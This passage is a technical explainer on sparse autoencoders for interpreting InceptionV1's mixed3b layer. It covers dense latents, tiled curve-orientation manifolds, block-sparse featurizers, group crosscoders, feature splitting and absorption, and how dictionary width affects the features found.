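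Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also point out that several dense latents could span the right directions even if none of them individually matches a feature of the model.

### Candidates in feature maps

No published study seems to have measured which latents are dense in a convolutional network, so the following candidates are hypotheses.

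The simplest property that a latent firing almost everywhere could track is overall activation strength. Because no channel in InceptionV1 is negative, any two activation vectors have a dot product of zero or more. With no offsets, a latent whose encoder points along the average activation would fire on every vector that shares an active channel with that average. If the average is (2, 1, 1), the latent's value is 11 for (4, 2, 1) and 1 for the weak vector (0, 0, 1). If the offset b, which is subtracted from the activation, equals the average, the latent fires only where the activation in that direction is stronger than usual. A second latent pointing the opposite way could fire where it is weaker. The pair would describe the contrast between object and background without identifying the object.

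Image borders are another candidate, and the closest counterpart to the position latents in language models. InceptionV1 adds zeros around the edges of its feature maps so that filters can reach the outermost positions. A position near the border therefore receives input unlike anything in the middle of a photograph. On the large grids of conv2d0 to conv2d2, a latent that fired on the whole outer ring would reach a density of only 3.5 to 7%. On the smaller grids from mixed3a onwards, it would pass the 10% threshold:

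| Grid | Positions in the outer ring | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 108 of 784 | 14% |
| 14 × 14 | 52 of 196 | 27% |
| 7 × 7 | 24 of 49 | 49% |

It would also fire in every image, although it would say nothing about what the image shows.

In the early layers, latents that fire almost everywhere could plausibly represent brightness. Gorton describes a latent in conv2d1 that responds fairly specifically to brightness gradients. Smooth shading is common in photographs, so the latent might fire often, but Gorton doesn't report how often. The same dictionary splits one polysemantic neuron into latents for several gradient orientations, colour contrast and more complex patterns. Gradients as a group might therefore be dense even if the latent for each orientation is fairly sparse.

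A researcher could take an existing dictionary, list the latents that fire on more than 10% of positions, and test whether each one correlates with the length of the activation vector, the distance to the border or the brightness of the surrounding pixels. Sun and colleagues used rank correlations above 0.4 to identify position latents. To test for a border effect, the researcher could also replace the zeros added around the border with a mirror image of the nearby activations and check whether the latent stops firing.

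A test for dead or dense latents has to include every spatial position. Objects usually lie near the middle of a photograph, so a latent that fires at the border might look dead if only the ten strongest positions of each image are counted, but dense on the full grid.

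## Continuous features cut into separate latents

The orientation of a curve in an image varies continuously, but a dictionary has to describe it with a finite number of latents. The curve latents of InceptionV1's mixed3b are among the best evidence that SAEs improve on single neurons, but they may also be one feature split across many latents.

### Filling the gaps between curve neurons

Each of the ten curve neurons in mixed3b responds less as a curve rotates away from the neuron's preferred orientation, and the response falls to roughly zero at about 45°. Together the neurons cover most orientations, with two large gaps and some smaller ones.

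Gorton drew artificial curves at a range of orientations and radii, fed them to InceptionV1 and recorded how strongly each latent responded. Some latents closely matched the known neurons. Others filled several gaps by responding to orientations that no neuron covered. Because only orientation and radius vary, the test is better controlled than a judgement based on photographs. But Gorton plots only a subset of the new latents and does not count the gaps that remain.

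Neuron 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last latent was a mistake, and trained two more dictionaries with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the latent for both curves fell, and those of the two single-curve latents rose. This supports the suspicion, but also means that the list of curve latents depends on the L1 penalty used in training.

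### What a list of latents loses

A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a continuous curve or surface in activation space. One example is the orientation of curves in an image. Its values form a closed loop, because an image curve at 359° looks almost the same as one at 0°. A dictionary tiles the loop if many of its latents together cover it, each active on a small part.

Suppose eight latents cover the loop at intervals of 45°, and exactly one fires for each curve, always with a coefficient of 1. The codes for curves at 0°, 45° and 180° then each have a single 1 in a different place. Any two of these codes are √2 apart, whether the curves differ by 45° or 180°. The latents are numbered arbitrarily, so their numbers don't indicate which ones are neighbours either. Real curve latents overlap, which preserves some of the order, but a researcher still has to discover that the latents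 belong together.

Tiling is a natural result of penalising every active latent separately. Suppose TopK allows two latents at a position with both a curve and fur. Describing the curve exactly would use both latents and lose the fur. Tiling the curve loses only the 5% calculated earlier for eight latents on a circle, and leaves a latent free for the fur. Fel and colleagues argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the tiled curve detectors are the predictable optimum of such a penalty. A wider dictionary can cut the loop into narrower slices. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study how SAEs scale in this situation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*.

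Language-model dictionaries have the same problem, but they divide the feature less cleanly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point of the manifold. In shattering, almost separate sets of latents cover different regions. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold. They trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B and mostly found dilution. For example, most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

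A researcher can try to regroup the latents after training. Bhalla and colleagues separated the groups much better with statistics of which latents tend to fire together or separately than by comparing decoder directions. Comparing directions failed because latents on neighbouring parts of a manifold need not have similar directions. They tested only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), with three latents for each.

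Tiling is less clearly a mistake in InceptionV1, because the network's own curve neurons also tile orientation and the next layer has separate weights for each. Fel and colleagues call the multiplicity of curve latents an artefact of the SAE, not a property of the network. But a list of these latents may still be a reasonable description of the mechanism, even if it describes the feature poorly.

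### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues start from a different model of the activations, which they take over from Bhalla and colleagues. Each activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds:

x = Σ mᵢ, summed over the features i that are present

Here mᵢ is a point on the manifold of feature i. If a feature has a single direction, its manifold is a straight line and the model reduces to the usual one. To describe an activation, we need to find both which features are present and where each one lies on its manifold. Only the choice of features should be sparse, not their positions, because a curve, for example, has a definite orientation whenever it is present.

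A block-sparse featurizer is a dictionary built on this idea. It divides its directions into blocks of b directions each, and it keeps or drops a whole block at a time. In the Grassmannian variant, the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1. If they form the columns of a matrix D_g, the featurizer computes

z_g = γ D_gᵀ x

for every block g, keeps the k blocks with the longest z_g, and adds up D_g z_g over those. The scale γ is a single learned number, and the encoder otherwise reuses the decoder's directions.

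For example, suppose a layer with four channels has the activation (3, 4, 1, 0), and one block consists of the first two axes and another of the last two, with γ = 1 and k = 1. The blocks have coefficients (3, 4) and (1, 0), with lengths 5 and 1, so only the first block is kept and the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0, 0). The length 5 measures how strongly the feature is present, and the angle of (3, 4), about 53°, gives its place on the manifold. If the activation changes to (4, 3, 1, 0), the same block stays active with the same length, and only the angle changes, to about 37°. A TopK SAE with one latent per channel and k = 1 would switch from the second latent to the first.

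The coefficients can be negative, unlike those of a standard SAE. With a ReLU, each block could cover only part of its subspace, such as one quarter of a plane. Fel and colleagues also tried a "vanilla" variant with a separately learned encoder, and a group lasso variant that shrinks every block towards zero and drops the ones that reach it. All three select blocks by length alone, so the result doesn't depend on which axes describe a block.

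### Recovering manifolds from artificial data

To test whether these dictionaries recover manifolds, Fel and colleagues built artificial activations from 128 known features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were straight lines, and the others were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of four features. After training the dictionaries, they matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence, and measured how much of the feature's variance that block alone reconstructed.

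The three variants had an average R² between 0.93 and 0.97 per feature, close to the 0.99 of a calculation that used the true subspaces. A TopK SAE reached about 0.53, even though it could use as many of its best latents for each feature as that feature had dimensions.

The artificial data satisfy the method's assumptions almost perfectly. Every feature lies in a space of at most three dimensions, all have the same typical size, exactly four are present each time, and there is no noise. Each dictionary's score also comes from its best settings in a sweep. The result is good evidence that SAEs fragment manifolds when manifolds exist, but it can't show that a real network's activations have this structure. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in their summary for general readers, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that block sparsity is unlikely to be the right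 assumption everywhere.

An independent test on similar data gave lower scores. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) trained the Grassmannian variant with 256 blocks of three directions, compared it with an SAE of the same size, and also grouped the SAE's latents after training using two statistical methods. In a second dataset, some features tended to occur together.

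| Average R² per feature | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping after training recovers much of the difference when features are independent. It works less well when they are correlated, because it can group two features that often occur together as if they were parts of one manifold.

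The blocks also split some manifolds. A split feature almost always ended up in two blocks, which covered nearly perpendicular parts of its subspace. Different features split in different training runs, but each stayed whole in at least one of the ten, so every shape could be recovered. Raising k from 4 to 8, when only four features were present, split every feature. Blocks also combined unrelated straight features, with up to three in one block. Modifying the selection rule so that overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data.

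Splitting also affects real networks. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained block-sparse featurizers on the vision transformers DINOv3 and CLIP, they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen feature. In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) used object labels to try to keep concepts together on DINOv3. They asked a language model whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated the same block shared a specific meaning. The score was 68% when they added the labels to the training loss, and 93% when they also used the labels to set the blocks' starting directions and adjusted the loss weights during training.

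### One block for all curve orientations

Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer on InceptionV1 with 16 directions per block, far more than the two needed for a plain circle. They then rotated a synthetic curve through 360° and recorded what each block contributed to the reconstruction. One block stayed active at every orientation, whereas each curve neuron or SAE latent responds only to a narrow range of orientations.

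The block's contribution traces a closed loop as the curve turns, and a Fourier series splits such a loop into simpler motions:

m(θ) = average + Σ (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ), for ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here θ is the curve's orientation, and p_ω and q_ω are fixed vectors. The term for each value of ω is called a mode, and it traces a loop in a plane ω times as the curve makes one full turn. The first three modes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance over orientations.

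| Orientation of the curve | Angle in mode 1 | Angle in mode 2 | Angle in mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 120° | 120° | 240° | 0° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° |

Mode 1 gives every orientation its own position, so it alone can distinguish any two curves. Mode 2 gives a curve and its opposite the same position, so it encodes orientation but not which way the curve faces. Mode 3 repeats every 120°.

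The higher modes help a later layer respond to a narrow range of orientations. A filter that reads only mode 1 responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle from its preferred curve, so its response falls to half its peak at 60°. If the filter weights modes 1, 2 and 3 equally, its response falls to half at about 29°.

They also make it harder to tell from decoder directions that separate curve latents belong together. On a plain circle, two directions 45° apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71. With the curve block's variance shares, and its average left out, the similarity between the contributions for two curves 45° apart is only about 0.26. A researcher comparing directions might recognise the nearest neighbours of a finely spaced latent but miss the loop as a whole.

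### Where the higher modes come from

A Fourier series can fit any closed loop, so finding some variance in the higher modes proves little. Fel and colleagues therefore ran a null test. They kept the first mode of the network's response to the rotating curve, replaced everything else with random noise of the same total variance, and passed the result through the same block.

| Share of variance | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
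|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's raw response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| First mode plus noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Triangular responses (calculated) | 42% | 30% | 17% | 8% |

The second and third modes are hundreds of times stronger in the measurements than in the null test, and the raw response contains even more of them, so neither noise nor the featurizer created them.

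However, this null test is easy to pass. It used 1,800 orientations, 0.2° apart, and drew new noise for each. A real layer responds almost identically to two curves 0.2° apart. Any smooth response that isn't a perfect sine wave puts most of its remaining variance into the first few modes, so it would exceed the noise by a wide margin.

The last row of the table gives a simpler explanation for the modes, which assumes that each curve neuron's response falls linearly from its peak to zero at 45° on either side. The resulting shares are close to those of the raw response. They do not depend on which orientations the neurons prefer, because shifting a response to another orientation rotates it within each mode's plane without changing its size. Some of the agreement is luck, since the real responses have less regular shapes, but the modes may reflect little more than the curve neurons' narrow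 ranges.

Earlier work found that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180° instead of every 360°. Fel and colleagues propose that this is because these neurons take their input from the second mode. The symmetry is consistent with this explanation, but testing it would require examining the weights between the layers.

The size of the block raises a similar doubt. Sixteen directions are enough to hold the channels of all ten curve neurons, so a researcher could build such a block by hand from the known neurons, and it would respond at nearly all orientations and have similar modes. The featurizer's contribution is finding the grouping without labels. A comparison with the handmade block would show whether the featurizer also found curve information outside those ten channels. Testing on drawn curves alone also can't show whether the block stays inactive on fur or straight edges, which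 matters because blocks on the artificial data sometimes merged unrelated features.

The strongest evidence for a single curve feature would come from editing the activations. A researcher could take a photograph with a curve at 0°, move its coefficients along the loop to 90°, and check whether the next layer responds as it does to a curve at 90°. Fel and colleagues made such edits in SDXL, an image generator, where moving within one block changed the shape of a pretzel. They report no such result for InceptionV1.

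### How large a block should be

Larger blocks always allow a better reconstruction, because a block of four directions can do everything that a block of three can. In the extreme case, a single block with 480 directions would copy mixed3b exactly and explain nothing. Fel and colleagues therefore compared dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy:

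total bits = choice of blocks + coefficients + remaining error + share of the dictionary

The last term spreads the cost of sending the dictionary over all the activations it describes.

Blocks save the most bits on the first term, which identifies what is active. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, the dictionary has 12,288 directions, and an SAE that could activate any 24 of them would need about 247 bits to identify them. Larger blocks also reduce the remaining error but require more coefficients, so the total can be lowest at a moderate block size.

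They measured this on the final layer of DINOv3, with 96 combinations of block size, number of blocks and k for each of the three variants. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance, which barely hurt image classification in their quantization test. The Grassmannian variant's descriptions were shortest with two to four directions per block, and these took fewer bits than single directions at every number of blocks and every k.

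That comparison keeps the number of blocks and k fixed, so a dictionary with three directions per block has three times as many directions and coefficients as one with a single direction per block. The description length counts both, but the comparison would be fairer if the one-direction dictionary used its own best width and L0. The one-direction dictionary is also a version of the same featurizer, with signed coefficients, not a standard SAE with a ReLU. For the vanilla variant, the best block size was between one and three, so single directions were sometimes as good as any block. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and trust only the overall trend.

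They also estimated how many dimensions a block uses. Their main measure, the stable rank, is the ratio of the block's total variance to the variance along its strongest direction. It levelled off between two and four on DINOv3, even for blocks of 16, and they conclude that features there are on average about three-dimensional. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about 10 in blocks of 16 for the Grassmannian and vanilla variants.

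In the InceptionV1 curve block, the stable rank can be well below the number of dimensions the activations span. If each mode traces a perfect circle, the strongest direction holds half of mode 1's share, or about 29% of the total variance. The stable rank is then about 3.4 (1/0.29), although the first three modes alone span six dimensions.

DINOv3 is a transformer, so these results don't establish the best block size for a convolutional network. Mixed3b is an early layer with narrowly tuned neurons, and its features might need more or fewer dimensions than those of DINOv3's last layer. Repeating the description-length comparison on Mixed3b would show whether blocks of 16 are worthwhile there or whether several smaller blocks fit the curve loop better.

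### Learning how latents rotate

Another way to restore the lost order is to keep separate latents but train the dictionary to capture how they relate. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) does this for mixed3b. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained jointly on several activation vectors, usually from different layers or models. In a group crosscoder, the vectors come from rotated and reflected copies of one image.

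Gorton used 16 rotations of each image, in steps of 22.5°, and their mirror images. For each position chosen in the original image, the method finds the matching position in all 32 versions and joins their activation vectors end to end. With 480 channels, this gives 15,360 numbers. The encoder receives only the 480 numbers from the original image, but the decoder has to predict all 32 vectors. The decoder direction of a latent for a curve at 0° therefore also has to represent the layer's activation when that curve is at 22.5°, 45° and so on. This direction consists of 32 parts, one for each version, in a known order.

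This makes it possible to recognise when two latents are rotated copies of each other. If one detects curves at 0° and the other at 90°, moving the parts of one direction by four places should make it match the other. Gorton calculated the cosine similarity for all 32 rotations and reflections and kept the highest value. A two-dimensional map based on these similarities had distinct clusters, which largely matched the families of mixed3b features researchers had earlier identified by hand. The map for a standard SAE had some structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but less clear boundaries between them.

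The parts of a single direction also show its symmetry. The parts of a curve latent matched only after a full rotation, while those of a line latent matched after a 180° rotation. Geometry predicts both results, so they are a good check that the method works.

The clearer clusters may not come entirely from the training method. The group crosscoder's map is designed to count rotated copies as similar, whereas the SAE's map uses ordinary cosine similarity, which doesn't account for rotation. Gorton also judges the clusters by eye. A fairer comparison would account for rotation in the SAE's map too, for example by comparing the latents' responses to rotated images, and would score both maps against the known families.

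A group crosscoder organises the tiles without merging them, so each orientation still has its own latents. It restores order only for transformations the researcher chose in advance. In Gorton's map, one cluster of "divots and corners" ranged from angular to curved shapes. Rotations and reflections don't change how sharp a corner is, so they gave the crosscoder no information about this second continuous property, which remained spread over separate latents.

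## What changes as the dictionary grows wider

Doubling a dictionary's width doubles the number of directions it can contain. The extra directions can represent features that the narrower dictionary missed, or they can divide up content that it already described. Either can lower the training loss, so a falling loss is not enough to tell which happened.

### Four uses for extra latents

Suppose a narrow dictionary for InceptionV1's mixed3b has one latent for object boundaries and eight for curve orientation. A wider dictionary can leave its additional latents dead or use them in four ways. It can find a new feature, such as a texture that had no latent before. It can split the boundary latent into one for fur boundaries and one for smooth boundaries. It can tile curve orientation more finely, with sixteen latents instead of eight. Or it can learn duplicate latents, which have almost the same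 direction and the same meaning.

An L1 penalty does little to prevent duplicate latents. Two copies of a latent with coefficients 1 and 3 give the same reconstruction and the same penalty as a single latent with coefficient 4. TopK discourages copies that fire together, because the second copy takes one of the k places without improving the reconstruction.

### A test for telling them apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) applies a method called stitching to language models, in which a latent from a wide dictionary is added to a narrow one. If performance improves, the latent holds information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If the narrow dictionary already has a similar latent, adding another counts the same content twice, but the new latent can replace the old one.

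Stitching picks out new features, but to tell splits, tiles and duplicates apart, a researcher has to compare the wide dictionary's latents with one another. Comparing their directions is not enough. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. Tiles can also resemble duplicates. If 32 latents are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

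What the latents respond to is more informative, especially on drawn images that change gradually:

| What the latents do | Adding one to the narrow dictionary | Response as the image changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find a new feature | Error falls | Follows a property that no narrow latent follows |
| Split a feature | Error usually stays the same or rises | Switches at a difference in kind, such as fur or no fur |
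| Tile a manifold | Error usually stays the same or rises | Passes from latent to latent in order as a curve turns |
| Duplicate one another | Error rises | The same for both, or divided between them arbitrarily |

Replacing two latents with one and adding their coefficients is a useful final check for duplicates. The reconstruction should stay almost unchanged if the latents are copies, whereas merging two tiles would make curves at different orientations look alike.

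Without drawn images, a researcher can look at which latents exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, which gives every pair of latents a coupling after allowing for how often each fires. The coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Separate tiles of one manifold should have strongly negative couplings. But fur and smooth boundaries would exclude each other too, so the method finds groups of related latents but can't determine whether they are tiles or splits.

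The test also needs a control for random variation. TopK dictionaries of equal width differed considerably between random seeds on DINOv2, so some latents in the wide dictionary will seem new only because its training started from different weights. Stitching between two narrow dictionaries trained with different seeds would show how often this happens.

### Absorption

In an ordinary split, the narrower latents together cover everything that the general latent covered. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains in the dictionary but doesn't activate where a more specific latent represents its direction instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

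Let g be the direction for a boundary and f a perpendicular direction for fur, both of length 1. A plain boundary gives the activation g, and a fur boundary gives g + f. A dictionary with one latent for g and one for f uses both on a fur boundary, with coefficients that add up to 2. If the latent for f is replaced with a fur-boundary latent of length 1 that points along g + f, the new latent reconstructs the fur boundary by itself, with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly, but the one with absorption is sparser, whether measured by the number of active latents or by the sum of their coefficients.

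The boundary latent must now stay at zero on fur boundaries, or the reconstruction would contain g twice. The encoder weights g − f do this by giving 1 on a plain boundary and 0 on a fur boundary. A researcher who looked at this latent's strongest examples would see many kinds of boundary and might call it a general boundary detector, although it misses every fur boundary.

Absorption raises the loss on fur that appears without a boundary, because the dictionary no longer has a latent for f alone. With λ = 0.1 and only these two latents, absorption still lowers the overall L1 loss as long as fur without a boundary is less than about an eighth as common as fur with one. The extreme case is a strict hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one.

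Chanin and colleagues demonstrated such a case with four artificial features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could fire only if a second, more general feature also fired, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present, and the specific feature's latent came to point in the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

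An absorbing latent also gives an ambiguous result in the stitching test. If the narrow dictionary has only the latent for g, its squared error on a fur boundary is 1, because f is missing. Adding the fur-boundary latent supplies f but counts g twice, so the squared error is still 1. The added latent contains new information, but the error does not fall until the latent for g stops firing on fur boundaries.

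One could test for absorption in InceptionV1 by checking whether the general boundary latent in Gorton's SAE also fires where the fur boundary latent does. Gorton does not report this test. Bozoukov's dictionaries might be less prone to absorption because their tied weights rule out a latent with the direction g and the encoder g − f. The TopK step could still set a general boundary latent to zero if enough other latents had stronger activations.

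A researcher could also estimate how much of the general latent's energy, meaning its average squared coefficient, has been lost to absorption. Suvorikova and colleagues match two dictionaries by distributing each latent's energy over latents in the other dictionary that fire in similar places. In an idealised version of the boundary example, the share of the general latent's energy assigned to the fur-boundary latent equals the share lost to absorption. The result would be harder to interpret in a complete dictionary, where all latents compete for the same energy.

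### Evidence from language models

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, in dictionaries for a language model. Chanin and colleagues found a simple case in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on words starting with a lower-case "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". They detect splits by training a linear classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They count a split when adding a latent raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. By this measure, sparser dictionaries split features more often.

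A split like this does little harm, since a researcher can find both latents and combine them. Losing the general category is more troublesome. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole, even though punctuation may be the property that affects the model's behaviour.

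Absorption is well documented in the same setting. One Gemma latent fires on most words that start with "s" but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the first-letter direction, but the latent fires about five times as strongly as the letter latent normally does, which makes up for the weak alignment. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the first-letter component from the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

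*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports absorption in every dictionary tested, with more in wider and sparser ones and average rates of up to about 0.35. These rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the letter latents do not activate at all and one other latent clearly dominates. First letters are unusually convenient to test because the correct label for every word is obvious. An equivalent test on mixed3b would need drawn images or photographs with labelled boundaries.

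A narrow dictionary also misdivides features, because it has too few latents to keep them apart. It can lower its error by merging features that often occur together, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls hedging. Changing the width may therefore replace one way of misdividing features among latents with another.

Leask's results suggest that no particular width gives the correct list of features. Stitching showed that narrow dictionaries are incomplete. Leask also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and found that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of latents from a narrower one. Chanin and colleagues cite a latent for "Einstein" that decomposed into parts for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask concludes that SAEs do not find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further ("canonical units"),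 and suggests choosing the width to suit the task.

Wide dictionaries can fail even when the features have no hierarchy or curvature. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations from random, independent features, about 60 of them active at a time. The directions learned by a TopK SAE had an average similarity to the true ones of 0.98 with 3,072 features, but only 0.18 with 12,288. Searching for better coefficients while keeping those poor directions hardly improved the result, so the trained encoder's choice of coefficients was not the main problem.

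### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs are one proposed remedy for absorption. They order the latents and train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the latents of the smaller ones. One dictionary might use the first few hundred latents, another the first few thousand, and the largest the full set. Each has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss adds up their reconstruction errors.

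In the boundary example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for g but nothing for fur. On a fur boundary, that dictionary's squared error is 1 if the boundary latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption would add 1 to the loss but reduce the sparsity penalty by only about 0.06 at λ = 0.1. The loss is therefore lowest when the boundary latent keeps firing and the full dictionary adds a separate latent for f.

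This works only if the general latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the specific one, and the researcher has to choose the sizes in advance. The smallest dictionaries are also the most prone to hedging. Nesting doesn't restore continuous features either. Matryoshka SAEs were among the five types of SAE in which Bhalla and colleagues mostly found manifolds diluted across many latents.

### How a common manifold can use up the width

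A manifold can take so many latents that rarer features get none. Michaud and colleagues describe this as a problem of allocation. Feature i occurs with probability pᵢ, the SAE assigns nᵢ latents to it, and L(nᵢ) is the average loss that remains when the feature occurs. The best dictionary of width N minimises

total loss = Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

This form assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption breaks these assumptions.

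If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and the best plan is to cover the N most common features. Ten times the width then finds ten times as many features. For manifolds, more latents can keep lowering the loss, and the model uses two power laws:

pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α))

L(n) = n^(−β)

A larger α means that features become rare more quickly down the list. A larger β means that the loss on a feature falls more quickly as it gets more latents. One more latent for feature i lowers the total loss by about β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β)). At the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent would help. Solving for nᵢ gives

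nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

If β is below α, γ is above 1 and the sum of i^(−γ) over all features is finite. Each common feature then keeps a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary becomes, so nᵢ is proportional to N × i^(−γ). The list of features found ends roughly where nᵢ drops to 1, which gives

features found ∝ N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many features (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The most common feature takes up about a third of all latents. If β is greater than α, no feature keeps a fixed share of the latents, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N.

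A wider dictionary can use its extra latents on a common feature instead of describing a rare one for the first time. This can happen when the common feature's loss falls slowly as latents are added. Each new latent still reduces that loss a little, and because the feature occurs often, the total reduction can be larger than the gain from describing the rare feature. When a feature's loss falls quickly, there is soon little left to gain, so further latents go to other features.

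Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. With β far below α = 0.5, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The formula for the gain reproduces this if β is 0.05. With 97 million latents on the manifold, adding one more there lowers the loss by 0.05 × (97 million)^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. On the same scale, a latent for a new feature lowers the loss by (3 million)^(−1.5), also about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

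### Whether real dictionaries behave this way

Michaud and colleagues offer this as a possibility but also give evidence against it. They trained SAEs on artificial spheres whose points were all the same distance from the centre. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with a β of roughly 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. But when they varied the distance between 0.5 and 2, to imitate features that fire with different intensities, the loss stopped falling at about 2d latents for a feature in d dimensions. The SAE had apparently learned two latents per axis, one for each direction, which is enough to reconstruct every point.

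The encoder's fixed threshold is a likely reason. Suppose a latent fires when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.9. When the feature has intensity 1, the latent covers orientations within 26° of its direction, a fairly narrow tile. At intensity 2 it covers those within 63°, and at intensity 0.5 it never fires. Real features vary in intensity, so this is strong evidence against extreme tiling in the two types of SAE that Michaud and colleagues tested, those with a ReLU and those with a learned threshold.

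TopK compares latents with each other instead of with a fixed value, so scaling the activation up or down need not change which ones it selects. The 2d limit may therefore not apply to Bozoukov's dictionaries, but even without it, curve orientation is unlikely to cause runaway tiling. With one active latent at a time on a plain circle, the squared error falls as 1/n², from 5% with eight latents to 1.3% with sixteen, so β is 2, far above α = 0.5. On a manifold with D continuous properties, β would be about 2/D, which would be below 0.5 only if D exceeded four. However, the curve loop in mixed3b bends through several extra dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues say they are unsure how such ripples affect scaling.

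Their estimate of α is weaker. They ranked the latents of two Gemma dictionaries by how often they fire and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on a logarithmic plot. They argue that α would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. This does not seem to follow from their definition of the slope as −(1+α), which gives α = −0.26 and α = −0.43, respectively. Taken literally, both values are below any positive β, which would put the dictionaries in the harmless regime.

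A negative α can't hold for an unlimited list of features, because the average number active at once would then be infinite, so the slope must become steeper among rarer features. Splitting and tiling also change the slope by replacing a common feature with several rarer latents. As a more speculative alternative, Michaud and colleagues consider the rates at which language models improve with size, which suggest an α of 0.07 or 0.34. With β = 0.05, the model's prediction depends heavily on which value is right:

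| α | Increase in features found for ten times the width |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 10 × |
| 0.07 | 9.6 × |
| 0.34 | 6.1 × |
| 0.5 | 5.0 × |
| 0.7 | 4.1 × |

### What is known about width in convolutional networks

The most direct evidence comes from a dictionary with 7,680 latents that Michaud and colleagues trained on mixed3b with an L1 penalty. They measured each latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour, expecting dense tiling to produce many values close to 1. A meaningful fraction of the latents had a neighbour that similar, but very few did in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some of the Gemma dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a similarity above 0.97, and in one that they examined more closely, each of these latents' nearest neighbour was dead.

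The close pairs in mixed3b could be tiles, but Michaud and colleagues point out that they could equally be duplicates, which an L1 penalty barely discourages. The Gemma dictionaries used a loss that counts active latents, which penalizes live duplicates more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a convolutional network. InceptionV1's activations are also never negative, which probably raises the baseline similarity between decoder directions. Two long random vectors have a cosine similarity near 0 if their entries can have either sign, but about 0.64 if every entry is replaced by its absolute value.

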